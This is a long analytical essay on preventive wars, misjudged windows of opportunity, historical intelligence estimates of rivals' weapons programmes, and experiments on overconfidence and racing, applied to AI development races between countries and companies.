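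In 1995, Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 in a standard dataset and found three preemptive attacks: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Their rarity is reassuring about crises in which each side fears the other will strike first. It is little evidence about closing windows, because a preventive attacker may act years before it expects a fight.

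Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used a broader definition than Reiter and classed between 19% and 33% of 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 as preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29%. His basic rule is that a war counts if a state content with the status quo attacks one that wants to change it. The rule cannot distinguish preemptive from preventive wars, and it works poorly for a state like Japan in 1941, which both wanted an empire and feared decline. The gap between Reiter's 4% and Lindley's 29% is largely due to their different definitions, and neither figure measures how often a perceived window was real.

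### Germany in 1914

By 1914 Russia was expanding its army and modernising its railways, and expected to finish by 1917. According to Levy, German military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in July 1914 that "we shall never hit it again so well as we do now". In Van Evera's reading, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought the window too small to justify choosing a war with Russia, France and Britain, but large enough to justify risking one so that Austria could crush Serbia.

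This long-term window helped create a short-term one. One Russian commander later explained that they knew Germany had reason to want a war before 1917, so they thought that failing to mobilise early could bring disaster. Russia ordered preliminary measures on 25 July, two days after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia. Bethmann and the Kaiser finally tried to restrain Austria on 29 and 30 July, but gave up after news of the Russian preparations arrived. Moltke argued that if Germany kept negotiating and the talks failed, it would enter the war on the worst possible terms.

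Germany's war plan made the haste worse. It required a surprise attack on the Belgian fortresses at Liège within days of mobilisation, which the army kept secret even from leading German civilians. Russian leaders did not realise when they took their first steps that German mobilisation would mean immediate war. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, nine days after the Austrian ultimatum.

The Russian programme was real, and the balance of forces was moving against Germany, but Van Evera calls the window unreal. His wider theory suggests this is because a change in numbers matters less when defence is strong. Suppose conquest requires three times the defender's strength. If Germany goes from having twice its opponent's strength to having half of it, neither side can overrun the other before or after the change, so Germany has lost little by waiting.

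The stalemate in France supports this view, but the eastern front fits it less well. Germany defeated Russia in 1917 and 1918, by which time its generals had expected Russia to be too strong. The war had wrecked Russia by then, so nobody can say how strong it would have been after three more years of peace. Germany's leaders also did not attack whenever they had an opening. They passed up a better chance in 1905, when Russia was losing a war to Japan and facing revolution at home.

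### Japan in 1941

Japan's decline was easier to see. The United States imposed an oil embargo in July 1941, and Japan's stocks would last two years at most. Japan had begun a naval build-up in 1937, and the Americans began theirs in earnest only in 1940, so Japan had a brief lead in the Pacific that American shipbuilding would end between 1942 and 1944. The war in Europe had also left British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia poorly defended. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, feared that Japan would be "a third-class nation after two or three years" if it did nothing.

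Japan's leaders were largely right about their lead and how soon it would disappear, but they barely examined what it could achieve. In early September the policy-making conference of ministers and commanders gave itself until 10 October to decide on war. It missed that deadline, but on 23 October the army chief of staff still opposed more analysis, saying, "We can't devote four or five days to study". A week later two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days even if they had to meet all night. Van Evera finds no sign that the conference ever seriously discussed whether Japan could win against a country with ten times its industrial power.

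The leaders also gave little thought to a compromise with Washington. In mid-October, Tojo's predecessor, Fumimaro Konoye, believed one was possible. Tojo objected that it would take too long, and he had already warned that the Americans might use an agreement to build up their strength and attack later. Van Evera thinks that if war had not come by the spring of 1942, it might never have come, because Japan's plan assumed a German victory that looked doubtful by then. The Soviet army began its counter-offensive outside Moscow on 5 December 1941, two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the deadlines made Japan act just before it could learn that one of its main assumptions was doubtful.

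It is hard to say whether Japan's decision to go to war with the United States in 1941 was irrational. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (Schweller 1992) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that it was rational, since a government that expects ruin if it waits may sensibly take a poor gamble. Levy gives a more psychological explanation, using Japan as an example of how people tend to accept larger risks when they face losses. Japan probably did have a strategic window in the narrow sense that its chances were better in 1941 than they would have been in 1943. But the window did not offer a chance for decisive action, because even a successful first year could not stop the United States from rebuilding and returning.

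### The United States, 1945 to 1954

The United States had a greater advantage over its rival and did not use it to attack. It was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet test of 1949, which came sooner than most American officials expected, and it kept a large lead for years afterwards. The monopoly was of limited use because the early stockpile was small and the Soviet army could have responded to an atomic attack by overrunning Western Europe.

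American officials did not feel dominant even after the stockpile had grown. In November 1950 General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the United States might be in danger of losing a global war. A military build-up then changed the mood, raising defence spending from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954. Van Evera, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, describes how policy hardened as well. In 1950 and 1951 Washington planned to respond mildly if the Soviet Union attacked Berlin, but from 1952 it planned to respond with general war. It also became more aggressive in Korea and drew up plans to strike the Chinese mainland if China intervened in Indochina.

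Some officials wanted to go further. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested in a speech that the country start a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned his remarks. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered, in a message to his secretary of state, whether duty to future generations required the country "to initiate war at the most propitious moment we could designate". By the end of 1954 his administration had formally rejected preventive war.

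Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction for his theory and offers several explanations. War looked very costly, and allies would have objected. Officials expected American superiority to fade into parity, not inferiority. Soviet policy softened after Stalin's death in 1953, so a later war no longer seemed inevitable. These conditions should also weaken the preventive motive on Levy's account.

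Schweller's broader explanation is that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. Levy thinks this is too strong, though he finds it plausible that democracies face more constraints than other states. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 counts against Schweller's claim, since one of its main causes was fear of Egypt's new Czech weapons.

The United States' decision to wait looks wise in hindsight because the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity and the two countries never fought a nuclear war, though this is a single outcome and luck may have played a part. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended in a nuclear exchange, historians might describe 1953 as a missed window.

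A more common example of a missed window is March 1936, when Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland and neither France nor Britain responded with force. According to Van Evera, France and Britain together spent about twice as much as Germany on arms in 1933, but Germany overtook their combined spending in 1935, so any window was closing fast. Hitler's propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later said that France should have attacked while Germany was weak.

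Levy reports that British leaders expected the shift in Germany's favour to be temporary. He also cites Scott Silverstone's argument that the British doubted that even successful force would solve their security problem. That doubt was reasonable, since a Germany beaten in 1936 could have tried again. But British leaders also misjudged Hitler, partly because he had spent three years proclaiming his love of peace. Such concealment makes real windows hard to see, so it leads states to miss them, which is the opposite of the error Van Evera emphasises.

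### Wars that never happened and reasons invented afterwards

Studies of wars over-represent windows that led to war. In the autumn of 1939 Stalin demanded bases from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. The three Baltic states gave in, so only Finland appears in lists of wars, although Stalin was exploiting the same opportunity in all four cases. Levy also points to power shifts that passed peacefully, such as the United States overtaking Britain at the end of the nineteenth century, and the Soviet Union and China building nuclear weapons, which the United States decided not to stop.

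This selection probably makes leaders look worse at judging windows than they are. If weak rivals tend to concede when a window is real, a disproportionate share of the wars that still occur will involve doubtful windows. The leaders who act also tend to be the most optimistic, as in the unilateralist's curse. Van Evera's ten failures may therefore be better evidence about who starts wars than about how leaders in general perceive windows.

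Leaders' motives are also uncertain, because they can cite a closing window to justify a choice they have already made. Levy warns that a state may present a war of aggression as a response to a rising threat. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that Germany had to strike or face certain annihilation sooner or later, but he had wanted to conquer territory in the east for years. In 1914 German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that the war would look defensive, and some historians argue that fear of social democracy at home drove them as well as fear of Russia.

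Talk of a closing window can influence decisions even when it is insincere. Van Evera thinks that Hitler's helped win over generals who had plotted to prevent war in 1938. Private discussions before a decision are better evidence of belief than speeches or later explanations, which makes the Japanese records especially valuable. It also helps to check whether people's policy views varied with how strong they thought their country was. In 1950, American officials who thought the country was weak urged caution, while commentators outside government who thought it was strong wanted a tougher policy. This pattern would be surprising if talk of windows were only an excuse.

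A state can be right that its window is closing and still lose the war. Lindley assumes that a state which starts a war and fails to win has miscalculated. He concludes that miscalculation has grown, because initiators won 73% of their wars in the nineteenth century and only 33% after 1945. But he also finds that states starting preemptive or preventive wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked. Suppose one of these weaker states has a 30% chance of winning now and a 10% chance in three years, and is right that war will come anyway. It should fight now, and losing would not show that it had miscalculated.

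Cases in which both rivals believed that time was against them are more informative, because what they show does not depend on who won. In the 1750s Britain and France each saw power shifting towards the other. In 1870 France's war minister wanted to fight before Prussia improved its rifles, while Prussia's army chief wanted to fight before France reformed its army. Levy suggests that at least one side in such a pair may have misjudged the balance of power or its trend. Both can be right only if they are measuring different things, as when a global power fears for its worldwide position and a regional power fears for its position in its own neighbourhood. These pairs are the best historical evidence that some leaders see windows that do not exist, but there are too few to show how often leaders make this mistake.

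### How far the cases apply to AI

The leaders in these cases usually had a fair idea of who was ahead. Japanese planners could follow the American shipbuilding programme, and the German general staff knew when Russia expected to finish its reforms. Their worst errors were about what a lead could achieve and whether waiting would be worse. A government considering decisive action on AI would face the same questions, and its lead would be much harder to see. Even the nuclear comparison is loose, since Eisenhower knew what atomic bombs had done to two cities, while nobody has yet used an AI lead to disarm or subdue a rival.

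The poor record of preventive wars is weak evidence about whether a sprint to stronger AI would succeed. Van Evera doubts that most windows are real because conquest is usually hard, and AI may or may not change that. Levy thinks a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack when it crosses an important threshold, such as the acquisition of nuclear weapons, and notes that standard measures of national power miss such jumps. If AI brings a jump of this kind, the closest precedents are few and mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the United States let the Soviet Union and China build nuclear weapons.

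The evidence about haste probably applies more directly. Japan's leaders had no time to ask whether they could win, and Germany's leaders gave up on restraining Austria just as they had begun to try. Neither failure depended much on the technology involved. An AI company or ministry that sets a three-week deadline because a rival seems close could fail in the same way, even if it is right about the rival. It might also act with much less conviction than Moltke or Tojo had, because shortening safety tests does less immediate harm than starting a war.

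## Past estimates of rivals' weapons programmes compared with the facts

The German and Japanese leaders who went to war in 1914 and 1941 had a fair idea of who was ahead, but governments facing a secret weapons programme often don't. Old intelligence estimates show how wrong such governments can be, because many contain predictions for specific dates that historians can now check. Four American cases are especially well known.

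| Subject | Estimate | What happened | Decision it influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | June 1942: Germany might drop bombs in 1943 | Germany decided against a full-scale effort that month | The United States moved from research to building a bomb |
| Soviet atomic bomb | July 1948: mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | First test on 29 August 1949 | No single decision |
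| Soviet long-range missiles | 1958: several hundred by 1960–61 | Four in 1961, against about forty American ones | A faster American missile build-up |
| Iraqi weapons | Before March 2003: a revived nuclear programme, plus biological and chemical weapons | Nobody could confirm any of it | The invasion of Iraq |

Three of these estimates overstated the rival's strength, and the estimate of the Soviet bomb understated it. A government that overestimates its rival may see a window of vulnerability that isn't there, or think that its own lead is about to vanish. One that underestimates its rival may think it has years to use a lead that is nearly gone.

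### The German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of atomic research in Chicago, warned that Germany might have bombs a year before the United States. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew. This was a reasonable guess, since German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, but it also helped Compton argue for speeding up his own project.

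Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, and a co-author explain the German decision in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. According to Time, Samuel Goudsmit, who led the American scientific mission that inspected German laboratories, later told the Senate that top German physicists had thought such weapons were a hundred years away.

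Allied officials learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence officers had concluded that the German project was not making progress. They could easily account for the movements of its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would need. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, agreed that a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not consider the matter closed until someone had explained reports that Germany had enough raw material. Goudsmit found strong evidence against a German bomb in November 1944, but Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the following spring.

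The British may have known much earlier. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* discusses Arnold Kramish's claim that a British spy, Paul Rosbaud, reported the German decision during the war, but there is little evidence for the claim.

### The Soviet bomb

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts of the responsible CIA office. In October 1946 it expected a Soviet bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years its analysts grew more confident and moved towards the later date. In July 1948 they settled on mid-1953 and thought the American monopoly would probably last another five years, but it lasted only fourteen more months. They repeated their estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

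Groves predicted that the Soviets would take 20 years to match the American achievement, and President Truman thought they never would, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

The CIA's main error was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals when analysts concluded from prewar geological surveys that the programme would run short. The Soviet Union had no known high-grade ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up supplies elsewhere and restricted exports of equipment.

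There was good evidence that the surveys were wrong. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in eastern Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in producing uranium metal, and the shipments were large enough for perhaps 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts did this calculation and saw that it didn't fit their estimate of Soviet ore, but they kept the estimate. Steury suggests that because most of the analysts were scientists, they trusted geological data more than reports from spies.

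Analysts also used the American project as a timetable for the Soviet bomb. This left out what the Soviets had gained from espionage, German scientists and knowing that a bomb could work. A follower can often go faster than the leader did, and governments that restrict chip exports could similarly overestimate China's distance from the AI frontier.

This estimate is hard to link to a particular decision, but it misled Americans debating preventive war about how much time they had. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, reports that a few weeks after the test the CIA's director denied having been taken by surprise. Yet the test came about ten months before the earliest date his analysts had estimated.

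According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that the intelligence effort against Germany succeeded because it was centralised under Groves, while the effort against the Soviet Union was not centralised. Centralisation may explain the quality of the information, but Groves was also slow to accept good information from the British.

### The missile gap

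The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In November a committee of experts warned President Eisenhower of a coming "missile gap". If the Soviets had several hundred missiles before the United States had many, the United States would face a window of vulnerability in which a Soviet strike might destroy most of its bombers on the ground and leave it unable to retaliate.

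Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the missile gap at RAND, later described how a secret 1961 estimate overturned the forecast of several hundred Soviet missiles. By his account, the Soviets had four missiles at a single site, which would make the forecast at least fifty times too high. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, but there was no missile gap on either figure.

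The Soviets could have built far more missiles in the years after their first test, and this was their only chance of gaining the ability to disarm the United States. Ellsberg also inferred that they had chosen not to try, which undermined the assumption that they were bent on world conquest. Another possible explanation is that their first missiles may have been too cumbersome to be worth deploying in large numbers. Either way, American analysts had treated an estimate of what the Soviets could build with maximum effort as a forecast of what they would build.

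British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and produced better estimates of the long-range missiles, so the American error was not simply due to a lack of information. However, the British estimates of shorter-range missiles were poor.

### Iraq in 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the American government asserted that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear programme, possessed biological weapons and was producing chemical ones. The presidential commission that investigated this intelligence failure concluded in its *Overview of the Report* that analysts had been too attached to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions. A Senate Intelligence Committee review also found that agencies had assumed a great deal. Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004) notes that President Bush used those assumptions in his case for action.

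The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, judged that before 2002 American agencies had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear estimates apparently got worse as war came closer. This is consistent with the accusation that analysts were trying to please the White House, but doesn't prove it.

There were also more innocent reasons for suspicion. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, and American agencies had badly underestimated its nuclear progress before the 1991 war, as a column in Jewish World Review points out. Saddam was deliberately vague about his weapons to deter Iran. In Debs and Monteiro's model, even a well-calibrated government will sometimes attack a state that isn't arming, but the commission's findings suggest that the United States was not well calibrated in 2003.

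### Which way most errors run

Famous failures are a poor guide to whether analysts usually overestimate or underestimate weapons programmes. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied American estimates of sixteen of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, counts nine overestimates among the sixteen, with the other seven underestimated or judged correctly.

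One of the nine cases, North Korea, is now doubtful. In the early 2000s American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and Montgomery argued in 2010 that such warnings reflected Washington's policy more than the evidence. That November North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges. The earlier warnings may have exaggerated its progress, but they were not baseless.

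Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite result from archives in several countries. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90% of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. If the 90% figure also holds for that period, fewer than one estimate in a hundred was an overestimate. He treats Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

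Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80% of those he could test were correct. They were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller thinks analysts had learned from their early failures.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose analysts assess a country twenty times, correctly report nineteen times that it isn't building a bomb, and exaggerate once just before a crisis. Counting estimates gives 95% accuracy, while counting countries may give one overestimate. Most countries never build nuclear weapons, so many correct but easy predictions can raise the average without showing how analysts perform when a leader is deciding whether to attack.

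Montgomery and Bollfrass disagree about the direction of the errors, probably in part because they cover different periods and in part because estimates are ambiguously worded. In 1965, for example, British analysts wrote that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to do so. A minister might read this as a warning that India was close to a bomb, although the analysts had not predicted that it would decide to build one. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass notes that frequent analysis of what a country could do may alarm policymakers more than the analysts' judgements warrant.

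That study compares American, British and West German estimates of India's and Argentina's nuclear programmes. Its most relevant finding for AI is that analysts did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race, though only the Indian case supports this. After India's 1974 test, analysts overestimated its interest in nuclear weapons, partly because they expected it to compete with China and Pakistan. They also seem to have been compensating for their failure to foresee the test.

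In *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, Latham compared about 300 American estimates of Soviet bombers and long-range missiles with figures compiled after the Cold War, and found that the estimates generally erred higher under more hawkish presidents. For land-based missiles, analysts overestimated Soviet strength under Eisenhower, underestimated it under Johnson, and mostly overestimated it again after Nixon's first years in office. This pattern is suggestive, but the estimates cover only eight presidencies, and Latham cannot completely rule out that tension between the superpowers affected both elections and estimates.

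Agencies have also clearly underestimated rivals in recent years. According to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*, American agencies told the new Trump administration in 2017 that North Korea was at least four years away from a missile that could hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. North Korea tested a missile with enough range that November, though it was less certain that the warhead would have survived the flight. Bollfrass points out that much older warnings had put this ability at about the right date, so the agencies were better at predicting the decade than the year, but a government planning a sprint or a sabotage operation needs to know the year.

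### Why the estimates went wrong

Analysts sometimes exaggerated on purpose, as a precaution. According to *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's history of its work on the Soviet Union, they hedged towards the most plausible worst case because they thought an underestimate could lead to defeat and an overestimate only to "over insurance". They rarely considered that Soviet programmes might partly be reactions to American ones, in which case over-insuring could increase the danger.

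Worst-case estimates also make it easy to count the same caution twice. Suppose a leader will act on a threat if its probability exceeds 10%, a threshold set low to allow for the danger of missing a real threat. The true probability is 8%, but analysts report 20% to be safe, so the leader acts. It would be better for analysts to report 8% and leave the caution to the leader.

The people who make estimates may also benefit from them. In the 1950s the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, favoured high estimates of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy disagreed, but their dissent had little influence. They competed with the Air Force for money, so they had an interest in lower estimates. Knowing who benefits from an estimate is therefore not enough to tell whether it is wrong.

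In Latham's model, intelligence can become biased even if nobody wants a particular policy. A president who already believes that a threat is serious will tend to think an intelligence director who agrees is more competent. A director who wants to keep the job therefore has a reason to suppress contrary evidence, even if the president sincerely wants the truth. The bias can produce overestimates or underestimates. During the Vietnam War, officials persistently underestimated the number of enemy guerrillas because President Johnson's administration believed it was winning. One CIA analyst found that captured documents indicated ten times as many guerrillas in a single province as the official figure, and his superiors shelved his memo.

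Secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting such errors. The 1961 missile estimate was classified above top secret, so most people who had worried about the missile gap could not learn that it was imaginary. Rivals also hide or exaggerate their own progress. Stalin kept his first atomic test secret, probably to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up, while Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Belfield and his co-author cite the AI expert Missy Cummings's argument that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, which could lead other countries to chase abilities that don't exist.

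Correcting a false belief in public has its own risks. In October 1961 a senior American defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech saying the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin days before, and the Soviets may have taken the speech as a deliberate humiliation.

Disproving the fear that started a weapons programme may also change very little once the programme has money, staff and new purposes. By June 1944 the American secretary of war was describing the atomic race with Germany in the past tense, but the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no German bomb, and officials threatened him with deportation if he told his colleagues why. By then the government also wanted the bomb for use against Japan, so the project did not continue simply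 because people ignored the evidence. The American missile build-up likewise did not slow after 1961.

### Whether it was a mistake to race

Belfield uses the German bomb and the missile gap to warn against a sprint to AGI. In both cases, brilliant and well-meaning people believed they were in a desperate race against a totalitarian enemy. Leo Szilard helped persuade the American government to start work on the bomb, and Daniel Ellsberg spent years working on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. Belfield argues that because neither enemy was sprinting, their work mainly hastened the arrival of dangerous weapons. He fears AI researchers could make the same mistake about China and wants them to check that a rival is racing before they support a sprint.

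People have to act on what they know at the time. In 1942 a German bomb was quite possible, and a Nazi monopoly would have been a catastrophe. Belfield and his co-author accept this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They write that American scientists were surely right to push for the sprint to build the bomb, given how little they knew about the German programme, and that not all sprints are mistaken.

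After this concession, the disagreement is about whether to continue the project in late 1944 rather than whether to start it in 1942. If a 10% chance of a German bomb was enough to justify racing, someone who put the chance at 30% in 1942 and 1% in late 1944 should have supported starting the project and later stopping it, unless there was another good reason to continue. Better intelligence would have helped in 1942, but by the end of 1944 the intelligence was good and only Rotblat left the project.

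Belfield's claim about the effects of racing is stronger for the bomb than for missiles. Without the war and the fear of Germany, the United States might well have taken years longer to build a bomb. But the Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile before anyone announced a missile gap, so the American reaction can only have affected how many missiles both sides built and how soon. Soviet leaders also misjudged their rival. In the 1970s they built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because they assumed that the United States was secretly continuing a programme it had ended.

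The United States started its bomb project to beat a German programme that barely existed, but the project also unexpectedly helped America's next rival, the Soviet Union. Soviet spies stole the project's secrets, which gave Stalin much of the research he needed and helped him build his own bomb sooner.

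## Experiments and wargames on timing decisions under rivalry

An intelligence agency can spend months on an estimate and have many people check it, but a leader who has to act on it may have a few days and a handful of advisers. Experiments and wargames let researchers watch people make decisions under rivalry and sometimes compare their beliefs with the truth.

### How well officials judge probabilities

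For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 probability judgements about world affairs from almost 2,000 national security officials in NATO and partner countries. He then measured their calibration, or how closely the probabilities they gave matched how often the statements were true. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time.

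Errors of this size compound when a window depends on several judgements. If an official rates three claims at 90% each, but such claims hold only 58% of the time, the chance that all three are true is about 20%, not 73%.

Overconfidence alone does not produce false windows, since an official can be just as overconfident that no window exists. But Friedman also found that the officials were too ready to believe that a statement was true, a bias towards false positives. If they show the same bias with AI, a minister who asks whether the country can make its lead permanent will get a more hopeful answer than one who asks whether the lead will fade.

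Officials answering survey questions alone may do worse than the institutions they work for. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports were well calibrated and that the analysts tended to be underconfident. Some of the individual error also seems easy to correct, because Friedman found that about two minutes of training improved the officials' calibration.

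### From confidence to attack

*Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether overconfidence is linked to aggression. About 200 volunteers played the leaders of invented countries in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. They could spend money on their armies or their economies, and could negotiate, threaten or attack. Before playing, they predicted how they would rank among all the players.

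On average, players expected to rank well above the middle, which they could not all do. More overconfident players were more likely to attack, and those who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more.

The players made their predictions before the game, so their attacks can't have caused their confidence. But the researchers did not randomly vary the players' confidence, so a taste for competition could explain both the high predictions and the attacks. The players were also volunteers rather than leaders, and the diamonds were not about to disappear.

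Even if confidence makes people attack, it doesn't necessarily make them hurry. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of winning now and a 40% chance in three years, and its leaders overestimate both by 20 points. They think their chances are 70% now and 60% later, so they are right that waiting would lose them 10 points. Their error may persuade them that war is worth fighting, but it creates a false window only if they exaggerate their present chances more than their future ones. A leader who is confident enough about the future may see no reason to act early.

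In an experiment that Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo reported in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), 12 to 16 people decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for only a few. The best-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With room for four, nine entrants would break even as a group, because the five losers would lose $50 in total, as much as the four winners gained. With eleven entrants, the group would lose $20.

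In some rounds luck decided the ranking, and in others the players' scores on puzzles or quizzes did. More people entered when skill mattered. The effect was strongest in groups whose members had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their earnings, and in those groups entrants lost money on average. Most entrants expected so many others to enter that entrants as a whole would lose money, but they expected to make money themselves. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that people neglected how good their competitors were, and in particular overlooked that the competitors had also volunteered because they thought they were good.

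AI developers may be in a similar position. A company whose founders think they can overtake the leading laboratories will mostly compete with companies whose founders thought the same. A government could likewise plan a sprint around its own engineers' talent and give little thought to its rival's.

The result does not hold for every kind of contest. In *Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2007), Don Moore and Daylian Cain found that people entered the contest too often when the quiz was easy and too rarely when it was hard. Players facing a hard quiz seem to have focused on their own difficulties and forgotten that their competitors would struggle too. Building superintelligence is hard, so a country that makes the same mistake could also underrate its chances and miss a real window.

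### Confidence that comes after the decision

Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney's *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011) uses a theory from experimental psychology to explain why governments that fear their rivals in peacetime are often too sure of winning on the eve of war. According to the theory, people weigh their options fairly impartially before making a decision. Once they feel committed, they focus on carrying out the plan, pay less attention to contrary evidence and become more optimistic. Johnson and Tierney argue that this happened in 1914, when leaders came to believe that war was unavoidable.

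If they are right, some of the overestimates historians find in the records resulted from the decision to act rather than causing it. A government could start an AI sprint out of fear of a rival and only later convince itself it would gain a permanent lead. The later confidence could still do harm. Johnson and Tierney think it makes leaders adopt overambitious plans and consider fewer bargains, so a government might turn down an agreement it would have accepted a month earlier.

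Much of the psychological evidence concerns small personal choices. In *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time* (1968), Robert Knox and James Inkster questioned 141 people at a racecourse. Those about to place a $2 bet rated their horse's chances at about 3.5 on a seven-point scale, while those who had just placed one gave about 4.8, although nothing about the horses had changed.

Knox and Inkster explained the jump by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict, and Johnson and Tierney include it among the biases that follow a decision. In a classic demonstration of dissonance, people changed their attitudes more when they freely chose to write an essay they disagreed with than when they had no choice. In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues reported that 39 laboratories, with nearly 5,000 participants, had tried to reproduce this result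 and found that people given a choice changed no more than people given none. This weakens one of the supports for the Rubicon theory but does not refute the theory, because the racecourse experiment was a different one.

### A race in which players could see the score

These experiments did not involve shifts in power, but Dustin Tingley (2011) tested the commitment problem in *The Dark Side of the Future*. His participants repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. As the theory predicts, they failed to agree more often when further rounds were more likely, which made future weakness matter more.

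In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a setting closer to AI. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

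Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing those earnings.

These rules make a little risk very attractive. The expected earnings below are for a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe.

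| Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All nine | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe choice turns a tie into a win, and that gain far outweighs the small added risk, even in the 90% group. A real rival might respond by choosing Unsafe too, but a player can choose Unsafe some of the time without being reckless or mistaken.

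Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the hypotheses that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Players in the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the signs of the estimates point this way.)

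The researchers then explored other explanations for the choices, and the best candidate was the opponent's last move. In their fullest model, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The link was weaker in the kind of model they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more aggressive than others throughout. In that model the odds were about 1.3 times as high, with a p-value of 0.057, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

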